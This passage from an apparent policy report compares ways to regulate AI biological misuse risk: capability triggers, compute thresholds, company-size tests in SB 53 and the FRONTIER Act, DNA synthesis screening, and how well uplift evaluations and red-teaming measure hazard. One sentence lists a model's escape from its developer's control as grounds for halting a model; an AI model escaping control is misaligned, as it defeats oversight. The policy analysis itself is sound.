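In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make some of this compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". He listed common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, better national preparedness, and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development.

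The post gives no biological threshold. Its only specific proposal on biology is to support California's AB 1864, a bill that would require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. The bill would control the physical steps, regardless of which model the customer used.

Lehane also wants to limit the requirements to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, leaving out startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. This limit is hard to reconcile with a capability trigger. If a startup's small model turned out to be excellent at hazardous biology, its capability would be a reason to cover it, but the company's limited resources would be a reason to exempt it. Lehane expects dangerous capabilities to spread beyond the leading laboratories, including to open models. OpenAI seems to mean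 general capability at the frontier, while Rivera means particular biological abilities in any model.

OpenAI's fuller plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), came out in June. It would require companies to assess their models for severe risks, including biological ones. It would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. Developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also undergo periodic independent assessments, but the plan does not specify those thresholds.

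The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the plan is written as a list of obligations, although its steps must happen in sequence and have unstated prerequisites. One prerequisite is an agreed method for evaluating CBRN capability, which CAISI would have to develop with the companies it measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The exemption for startups counts against the suspicion that OpenAI simply wants to burden smaller rivals, but it does not solve the small-model problem.

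### When a voluntary threshold becomes law

A company can define its own threshold, test its own model and decide what to do about the result. A law may assign each of those jobs to someone else.

California and the European Union have so far left companies to define much of the capability thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its required safety document under California's frontier AI law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. California's law defines catastrophic risk, and OpenAI describes its own procedures for managing it. Rivera's proposal would have CAISI define the thresholds, so that two companies with equally capable models would face the same duties. Changing a definition would take longer than Anthropic's revision did, but a company could no longer change a threshold just as its model approached it.

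EU law also allows a public authority to designate a specific model as covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, whereas US bills tend to rely on high compute thresholds combined with training cost or revenue. Designation spares most startups from testing, but only if the authority has another way to find dangerous models.

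According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the main federal bill would base coverage on compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which a new under secretary of commerce could raise. It would therefore not introduce a capability trigger. The under secretary would also license independent organisations to assess developers. Only very large developers would need one of these organisations to judge whether their safety practices were adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

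Outside testing would be a smaller change for the leading companies than for anyone else. OpenAI already works with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that their work on biological-misuse safeguards led to improvements. The startup has no such relationship, and under a capability trigger it might need one before releasing anything.

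The proposals disagree most about what should happen after a bad result. In OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi asks what the government would do if a test came back "flashing red", and expects officials to intervene whether or not the law gave them the power. The same post quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who approves of the limit because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, is less likely to turn into a licensing system.

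FAI reports that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill's text, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a much broader judgement than whether a model helps novices, and a developer could fail the capability test and still argue that its model does more good than harm.

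For open-weight models, when a duty takes effect matters more than the size of the penalty. Rivera points out that once people have copies of a model, there is no effective way to monitor or control how they use it. A suspension order could stop the startup from distributing its 7-billion-parameter model, but it could not recover the copies already downloaded, so a capability trigger would have to take effect before the first release.

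## The case for company size or physical controls instead

If a capability trigger takes effect before release, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Critics of both model-based triggers would avoid this by attaching the duties to something easier to identify. Some would regulate the few large companies that build the most advanced models. Others would regulate only the firms and laboratories that turn biological designs into physical substances. Under either approach, the startup with the 7-billion-parameter model would have no biological misuse duties.

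### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for a company-size threshold. Dean Ball is the policy analyst who later approved of the limits in OpenAI's plan, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten such firms in the United States.

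One argument for basing duties on the company is that models change much faster than the companies that make them. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would have applied to all three models without amendment.

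A size threshold also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute, such as whether the operations in a failed training run count if the developer restarts it, and whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but two states might answer them differently, so that the law covered a model in one state and not in the other. A company could divide its research among subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold. But courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt to do this would be fairly obvious.

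Their objection to a capability trigger is that if the law applies only once somebody finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This could do serious damage, because the public depends heavily on the large companies' own research into what their models can do. A company that the law already covers because of its size has less reason to avoid looking, since a bad result would not bring it under the law.

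This objection is strong against a trigger based on the developer's own tests. It is weaker against Rivera's proposal, because the government would test the model. But a developer that has never looked for dangerous biological capabilities can still truthfully report that it suspects none.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that no test of a single model would find. A company might have a very capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous non-public biological data, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together. A company might also guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to vet staff with access to its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight.

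This comparison suits the largest companies better than the startup. A firm with one small open-weight model has few internal systems to supervise, and most of the biological risk it creates comes from the model itself.

### Size thresholds in state law

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, uses both compute and company size. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

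A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets the company's own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In its transparency reports, the company must include the results of its risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Under SB 53, compute and revenue therefore determine whether a company is covered, and capability then affects what it must do.

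According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. This gives a company some reason to write its thresholds vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. An earlier version of the bill would have added outside audits, but only from 2030, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

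Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with laws that require frontier safety frameworks, including New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared RAISE with a 2025 draft of SB 53, found that both applied only to large developers of frontier models. CSIS notes that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53's deadline depends on the incident's severity, and that RAISE lacks whistleblower protections.

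The third state is Illinois, with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety. As introduced, the federal bill would stop all three states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

### The federal proposals

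Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Obernolte said that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and spending. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) incorrectly describes it as setting obligations according to what a system can do.

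Every developer above the compute threshold would publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Large developers would also write a framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit each year. They would choose their own risk thresholds, as in California, but the department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Very large developers would also need a continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. Each violation of the reporting or assessment duties could cost up to $1 million a day.

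Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says builds on a framework the company published in June. The framework would cover developers that train very large models and also have either high AI revenue or high research spending. These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

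The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that these standards are high and that Anthropic would be among the companies regulated. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would not have to go to a judge first.

The size tests differ more than the duties do.

| Law or proposal | Size test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | Revenue above $500 million | One year |
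| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Three years |
| Anthropic's June framework | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | One year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | AI research spending above $1 billion | One year |

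All of these except the last also require the developer to have trained a very large model. Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover a laboratory that has trained one and spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money but has no revenue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would impose only their lightest duties on it, because both require some revenue for the heavier ones. A discussion draft of the federal bill had used revenue alone, with a $500 million threshold, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June. The introduced version covers more developers that spend heavily and have little revenue, but it still exempts those with no revenue from the heavier duties.

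The bill also settles, at least in part, what baseline a model's help should be measured against. Help with a biological weapon counts towards catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available". But under the U.S. House of Representatives text, information counts as public only if people can find it in similar form somewhere other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model). A company therefore could not excuse its new model by showing that last year's open-weight model gave the same answers. This rule is sensible, and a capability trigger could use it too.

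Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version, which would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these reported changes would bring smaller developers under the law.

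### The small company with a hazardous model

None of these rules would cover the startup, even if its model turned out to be excellent at hazardous biology. The company has spent about $440,000 on computing for the main training run, while the thresholds are hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The exemption is deliberate, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare small companies and focus the government's few technical experts on the frontier.

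Biological design tools would mostly escape a company-size trigger too. A university laboratory has no large AI revenue and doesn't spend $1 billion on research into general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a tool that only designs proteins would probably fall outside it whatever its size.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this gap hard to close. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. If a model trained with 10^25 operations began to give novices serious help with biological weapons, the department could not lower the compute threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law. This one-way rule protects startups from a regulator who wants to expand the law, but it rests on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will stay limited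 to the models trained with the most compute. California's SB 53 is more flexible because, from 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, although the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, size-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough. They consider a second set of rules for companies behind the frontier, which would work only while there were few such companies. Strict limits on possessing capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest. They are most confident in recommending a large investment in making society harder to attack.

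### Controlling the physical steps

Physical controls fill part of this gap because they work the same way whoever built the model. A biological design is only information until somebody makes it, which usually starts with obtaining DNA. Many customers order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and some laboratories have benchtop machines that make it. A supplier can screen an order by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. A rule requiring this screening would place no duties on the startup, and a supplier would not need to know which model a customer had used.

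Protein designers have made this case. In March 2024, members of the field launched an initiative for the responsible use of AI in protein design, with ten commitments that 186 people had signed by April 2025. Rivera reports that several protein designers at a January 2025 workshop argued that a tool's output is not itself a hazard, and that a hazard may arise only when somebody makes the design. They stressed that their tools are often wrong, and that a scientist may have to make and test many candidates to find one that works.

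Rivera agrees that this is true today but doubts it will last. As the tools improve, more of their designs may work, and users will need to test fewer of them. He also thinks it is better to spot a threat while it is still a design than after somebody has made it.

### The sceptics

Ball argued for physical controls in early 2024, before he proposed regulating companies. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he doubted that language models added much to biological risk, since they learn from the internet, which attackers can already search. He cited a RAND study in which some groups planned a hypothetical attack using only the internet and others also had a language model. The study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

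Ball also argued that information is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because the work takes specialised equipment, expertise and a great deal of experimentation. Even with AlphaFold, researchers still need experiments to learn how a protein behaves inside a cell. Ball thought anyone with the skill and equipment to do that work probably wouldn't need AI.

The first part of this case is weaker now than when it was made. The RAND study tested written plans made with models that are now several generations old, and its statistically insignificant result does not prove that the models gave no help. By 2025 Ball himself, with Ramakrishnan, listed help with biological weapons among the risks that frontier systems may soon pose. Anthropic's results with Mythos 5.2 also suggest that newer models help more, but they came from a research exercise rather than laboratory work, so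 they do little to answer Ball's point about practical skill.

Ball's other argument would hold even if AI added a lot of risk. He wrote that software spreads too easily to control and that somebody planning an attack will not file reports with the Commerce Department. His example was CodonBERT, a language model for designing messenger RNA sequences that would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. To keep such tools from a determined attacker, the government would have to remove models, datasets and ordinary programming tools from the internet, which he thought would take something like China's Great Firewall.

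He would instead control exports of the machines that make DNA and RNA, require DNA and RNA suppliers to screen orders, and require data centres and remotely operated laboratories to check their customers' identities. The data centre checks would control access to computing, so even this plan does not rely on biological controls alone.

Ball's argument works well against duties on cheap open-weight tools, which an attacker can download and change. It works less well against duties on a large company that runs its model on its own servers, because the company can refuse a request or close an account, and the attacker cannot simply remove the safeguard. The argument is much stronger for the startup, which is about to release its weights. But a duty to test before release would still apply to the startup and not to the attacker, and it could stop a dangerous model from reaching the internet.

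### The weaknesses of screening

DNA screening can replace duties on models only if it is compulsory, and in September 2025 it was not. The US health department had issued guidance to suppliers in 2023, and the White House science office issued a framework in 2024, which the Trump administration then set out to revise. Rivera found that adoption of the best practices was still voluntary. No federal body had authority to audit suppliers, and private tests suggested that some screened poorly or not at all. The United Kingdom had also issued guidance, and New Zealand was considering legislation.

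California's AB 1864, the screening bill that OpenAI supports, would make federal screening standards compulsory, so it would be only as effective as those standards. Rivera wants Congress to put one agency or independent body in charge of screening policy and have it test suppliers' systems, though even he describes the tests as voluntary.

Screening also has a technical weakness that better enforcement would not fix. The software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it can miss a dangerous sequence from a biological design tool that resembles nothing in the database. Rivera cites a study in which several popular screening tools missed more than 10% of the dangerous sequences that researchers had redesigned with AI. The developers then updated the screening tools, but they will have to keep doing so as design tools improve. Rivera proposes screening sequences by function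 instead of similarity, and he wants the government to fund the research this requires.

He also objects that screening comes at one of the last points before somebody could build a hazard. He would keep it as one layer among several, because different layers rarely miss the same things. Suppose a check on the model stops nine in ten dangerous designs, and screening independently stops nine in ten of the rest. Together they let through one design in a hundred, compared with ten in a hundred for screening alone.

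A size threshold would leave the startup's model with only the second layer. Screening also covers only some of the ways a chatbot might help, because a supplier sees only the DNA order. The supplier would have nothing to screen if the startup's model helped a novice solve a practical problem in the laboratory.

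## How well training compute predicts hazardous biological capability

Company-size rules and high compute thresholds would both exempt the startup with the 7-billion-parameter model. Whether that is reasonable or dangerous depends on how good models trained with little compute are at hazardous biology. Training compute is a poor guide to what biological design tools can do. It is a better guide for general-purpose models, but the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

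### AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion

Rivera complains that Executive Order 14110 would have covered AlphaFold 3 but not RFdiffusion. AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train, slightly above the order's biological threshold of 10^23. RFdiffusion took 2.14 × 10^20, about 1/470 of the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the computing would cost about $97,000 for AlphaFold 3 and about $150 for RFdiffusion.

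Like RFdiffusion, RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts protein structures, took little compute to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) calculates that its training used at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, based on four weeks on eight processors. That would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 cloud prices, or about $260 at Heim and Koessler's more optimistic price. A single research group could afford either.

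Rivera compares two models that perform different tasks, so his comparison doesn't show that compute is useless for ranking models that perform the same task. His view that RFdiffusion could do more harm is plausible, but it is based on the kind of tool RFdiffusion is, not on measurements of either model.

ProteinGym, a public set of benchmarks, gives a fairer comparison. It compares models' predictions of how mutations will affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Rivera reports that GEMME, a lightweight model with a few simple parameters, came tenth of the 72 models with results on it. GEMME beat some much larger protein language models, which learn from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, but a regulator who used compute to identify the best models for this task would have chosen some of the wrong ones.

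### Newer protein and genome models

Several recent models would exceed the old biological threshold. Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf*, the download page for the largest of the ESMC protein language models, lists the training compute for three sizes. The figures below for Evo 2, the successor to the genome model Evo, apply the standard formula to the parameter and token counts in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. The figure for the original Evo uses the same formula with counts from NVIDIA. These results are approximate because neither Evo model has the usual language-model design. The ESM3 figure is rougher still because it is inferred from Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts Evo 2's compute at about twice ESM3's.

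| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10^20 | 0.002 |
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | 0.004 |
| ESMC, 300 million parameters | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Evo, 7 billion parameters | About 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| ESMC, 600 million parameters | 2.17 × 10^22 | 0.22 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 |
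| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 |
| ESM3 | About 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The smaller Evo 2 is so close to the threshold that rounding its parameter count could determine whether its developers had to report it. AlphaFold 3 is also not far above the threshold. Halstead's list of models over 10^23 includes ESM3 but not AlphaFold 3, so analysts may already disagree about whether AlphaFold 3 exceeds the threshold.

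Most biological models are much smaller than those at the bottom of the table. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of which have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Only a few have compute estimates, which range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks the supply and quality of data limit these models' capabilities more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for misuse.

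At recent growth rates, the small specialised tools would take years to reach a compute threshold. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021, followed by a slowdown. Since then, according to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold a year for the largest specialised protein models. If successors to RFdiffusion grew at the second rate, they would take nearly eight years to reach 10^23. That estimate is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's interval for the second rate runs from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year, so it could take anywhere from three years to more than sixty.

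### Does more compute make a biological model better?

Training compute sometimes clearly predicts biological capability. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the information about protein structure in ESMC models improves predictably with training compute. The larger Evo 2 model, trained with about 22 times the compute of the smaller one, completed genes more accurately. These comparisons are informative because the models within each family are similar.

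The improvement doesn't extend to every task. *AI for Biologists* (2026) finds that larger protein language models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than earlier ones, which fits GEMME's high rank. It suggests that language models improve with size because language has a shared grammar and a stable vocabulary, whereas biology spans everything from molecules to whole organisms and researchers know little of its "grammar". New kinds of data and models designed for them may therefore help more than making models larger.

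Ali Madani of Profluent, a company that designs proteins with AI, also emphasised data. He told Fortune (2025) that the company's scaling laws are mostly about training data, and that protein modellers are nowhere near running out of it. Data and compute are only partly separate, because training on more sequences takes more compute. However, better-chosen data can improve a model without additional compute.

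Model design matters as well. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that Evo 2 was better than Evo at designing viruses that infect only bacteria, and gives the improved architecture as the likely reason. Brixi and colleagues also found that, on a harmless design task, using more inference compute brought Evo 2's designs closer to the target. A threshold based on training compute would miss both improvements.

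None of these results shows how hazardous ability changes with compute. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports no known comprehensive study of how more data affects performance even on the ordinary task of predicting how well a protein variant works. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database, or about 28, have a reported risk-related evaluation. Roughly two-thirds of those are leading general-purpose language models, which leaves about nine specialised models, far too few to establish a trend. Biohub is an exception in having tested ESMC on specific tasks relevant to misuse before releasing the weights.

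Excluding data from training can affect a model's hazardous capabilities more than the amount of compute used. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, as the developers of Evo had done. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses worked, and that its output was essentially random when it was used to generate such proteins. Rivera reports a similar effect in the open version of ESM3, which did much worse on viral proteins than a small version trained without the filter. As released, the biggest model in the table was therefore among the weakest in the area that most worries biosecurity specialists. Fine-tuning has restored abilities that developers withheld in training, so such a gap may not last once the weights are public.

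### Models made from other models

Many biological models are fine-tuned from existing models. Epoch AI found 253 such models among the 1,196 it examined, about one in five, and 58 of those were based on the ESM-2 family of protein language models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For the largest ESMC model, 1% would be 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the old biological threshold. A group could therefore fine-tune ESMC into a more capable tool without having to report it, unless the law also counted the base model's compute.

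ESMFold2 shows why it matters whether the law counts the compute used to train a base model. Biohub trained this structure predictor on top of the largest ESMC model, leaving ESMC's parameters unchanged. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* claims that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests. The weights are available to anyone. If the law counts the base model's training, ESMFold2 is over 10^23 operations. If it counts only the extra training, the developer of a model as good as AlphaFold 3 might escape the duty that would have applied to AlphaFold 3.

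Distillation can reduce the computing resources needed to use a large model's abilities, as well as to copy them. The Arc Institute describes how Fang and colleagues distilled Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds inside cells. The compact model cut the time and memory needed for later uses by a factor of 500 and beat existing models at predicting which parts of the DNA touch. The reduction applies to running the model, not training it, and the task is narrow and harmless. But an attacker would also want a model for a narrow task and wouldn't mind losing Evo 2's other abilities.

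### General-purpose models

Halstead accepts that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which criticises reliance on compute, traces this belief to scaling laws that researchers at Baidu described and OpenAI extended to the design used in today's language models. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Because the two should grow together, compute became the most convenient single measure of scale.

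Biological misuse depends on performance at particular tasks, which can change less regularly with scale than overall prediction error does. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* cites a meta-analysis by Lourie and colleagues of 46 tasks, only 39% of which improved predictably with scale. On the others, performance fell, moved up and down or followed no trend. A regulator can expect a model trained with ten times the compute to be better in general, but not necessarily at troubleshooting a virology experiment.

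There is still good reason to expect some relation between training compute and hazardous biological capability. Helping a novice in a laboratory takes reading, reasoning and broad scientific knowledge, and language models have improved at all of these as they have grown. The cleanest test would be to ask the same virology questions of a family of general-purpose models that differed only in training compute. Comparing a company's successive products is less useful because other things may change between them. Anthropic's graders thought Mythos 5.2 saved research teams more time than Opus 5.5 had, but the two models may also differ in their data and training methods.

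*Beyond Training* calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", partly because capability also depends on inference compute. Training compute certainly does not fully determine capability, but Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that it can still predict capability.

### How quickly smaller models catch up

Even if compute perfectly ranked today's general-purpose models by hazardous biological capability, a fixed threshold would miss a growing share of hazardous models, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this progress as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules.

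Suppose that a model first gives novices serious help with biological weapons at 10^26 FLOP. The time until a smaller run can produce the same ability is

years = log(reduction in compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

A run of 10^25 FLOP could match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run once the compute required falls tenfold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that takes log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. The startup's run of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP needs a reduction of about 160-fold.

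| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach the startup's 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

The threefold rate is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. The estimate's uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold reduction would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than that range allows. The sixtyfold rate is an assumption about what might happen if small developers could also distill the leaders' models. Ruiloba Portilla reported a similar 73-fold yearly fall in cost, but for running models at a given performance, not for training them.

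These rates are for general performance, and progress in biology could be slower or faster. A small model has less room to store obscure facts, which would slow progress. A developer might speed it up by training a small model mainly on biology.

Chips also get cheaper over time. On Heim and Koessler's figures, at the threefold rate, the smaller run would cost about $3.5 million by the time it could match the larger one, a twentieth of the larger run's original cost. Europe's threshold of 10^25 might still apply to the model, but California's threshold of 10^26 would not, even if the model did very well on a biology test.

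Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models. This doesn't necessarily make dangerous models smaller, because an open-weight model may have taken as much compute as the earlier closed model it matches, in which case a compute threshold could still cover it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The estimate also measures general capability, so a model four months behind overall could be further behind, or level, in virology.

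The startup could wait for efficiency to improve, or fine-tune an open-weight model that somebody else spent $70 million training. Fine-tuning could take months instead of years, and the startup itself would use very little training compute.

### Being first and being widely available

Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. If large training runs kept growing at the fourfold yearly rate that Heim and Koessler estimated, and efficiency also improved threefold a year, each year's gain for the largest models would equal that from twelve times the compute with the old methods. After 2.1 years, when training a model with the dangerous ability would take only 10^25 FLOP, the leading developer's runs would be about 18 times as large as at the start. On these assumptions, the startup would always be well behind the leading developer.

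This supports Transformer's argument that a regulator who tests the largest models will see a new hazard first. Early detection matters most when nobody knows whether the hazard is possible. A test of one large model can then show everyone that it is, and a government might have two years to improve DNA screening or prepare vaccines before much smaller developers could train a model with the same capability. The leading developer can also keep its model on its own servers during that time.

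A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen doesn't become safer when a newer model can do more. If the leading company closes an attacker's account, the attacker could instead use a small open-weight model that has this ability. Because a pathogen released once can spread, the number of people with access to an ability that can cause serious harm may matter much more than who had it first.

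A high compute threshold can therefore provide a warning about general-purpose models, but its protection declines over time unless the law can cover smaller models after the warning. The length of the warning is very uncertain. Two years might be enough to change a law, but the seven months implied by the sixtyfold rate almost certainly would not be.

Tests of the largest biological models may give no warning of what smaller design tools can do. Transformer's argument assumes that the largest models develop new abilities first, but RFdiffusion could design new proteins after being trained with less than a six-hundredth of the compute used to train AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures. A regulator who tested only the largest biological models would have missed RFdiffusion.

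## Whether capability tests are reliable enough to trigger a legal duty

A compute threshold would have missed RFdiffusion, and a capability trigger would have caught it only if someone had a test of how much the tool could help an attacker. Few such tests exist for biological design tools. Many exist for general-purpose models, but their results conflict. Leading models outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, yet the largest laboratory trial found no clear evidence that models help beginners finish the work.

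### What each kind of test can show

The quickest test to run is a question set, in which testers give the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

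Such high scores have made question sets less useful. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial explains that companies used to help rule out biological risk by showing that a model did worse than experts. A model that does better may still be unable to teach a beginner, so a high score doesn't establish whether the model poses a risk. A low score can still help rule out risk, which benefits small developers. If the startup's 7-billion-parameter model scored far below the experts, and fine-tuning did not close the gap, a regulator could reasonably leave it alone.

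Expert red-teamers need only one success to prove that a model can do something. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could assist with the trickiest stage of making a known virus. But experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value red-teaming for such discoveries but argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming alone cannot show whether a model helps non-experts in general.

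Computer-based tasks require a longer piece of work, such as a written plan or code that solves a biological design problem. They are closer to what a scientist or an attacker would do, but they leave out physical laboratory mistakes such as spills and contamination.

Testers in a controlled trial measure uplift by randomly giving some participants a model and others only the internet, then comparing the groups. Trials in a real laboratory come closest to measuring what most companies' biological thresholds describe, but they are slow. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the largest trial was running.

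### The largest laboratory trial

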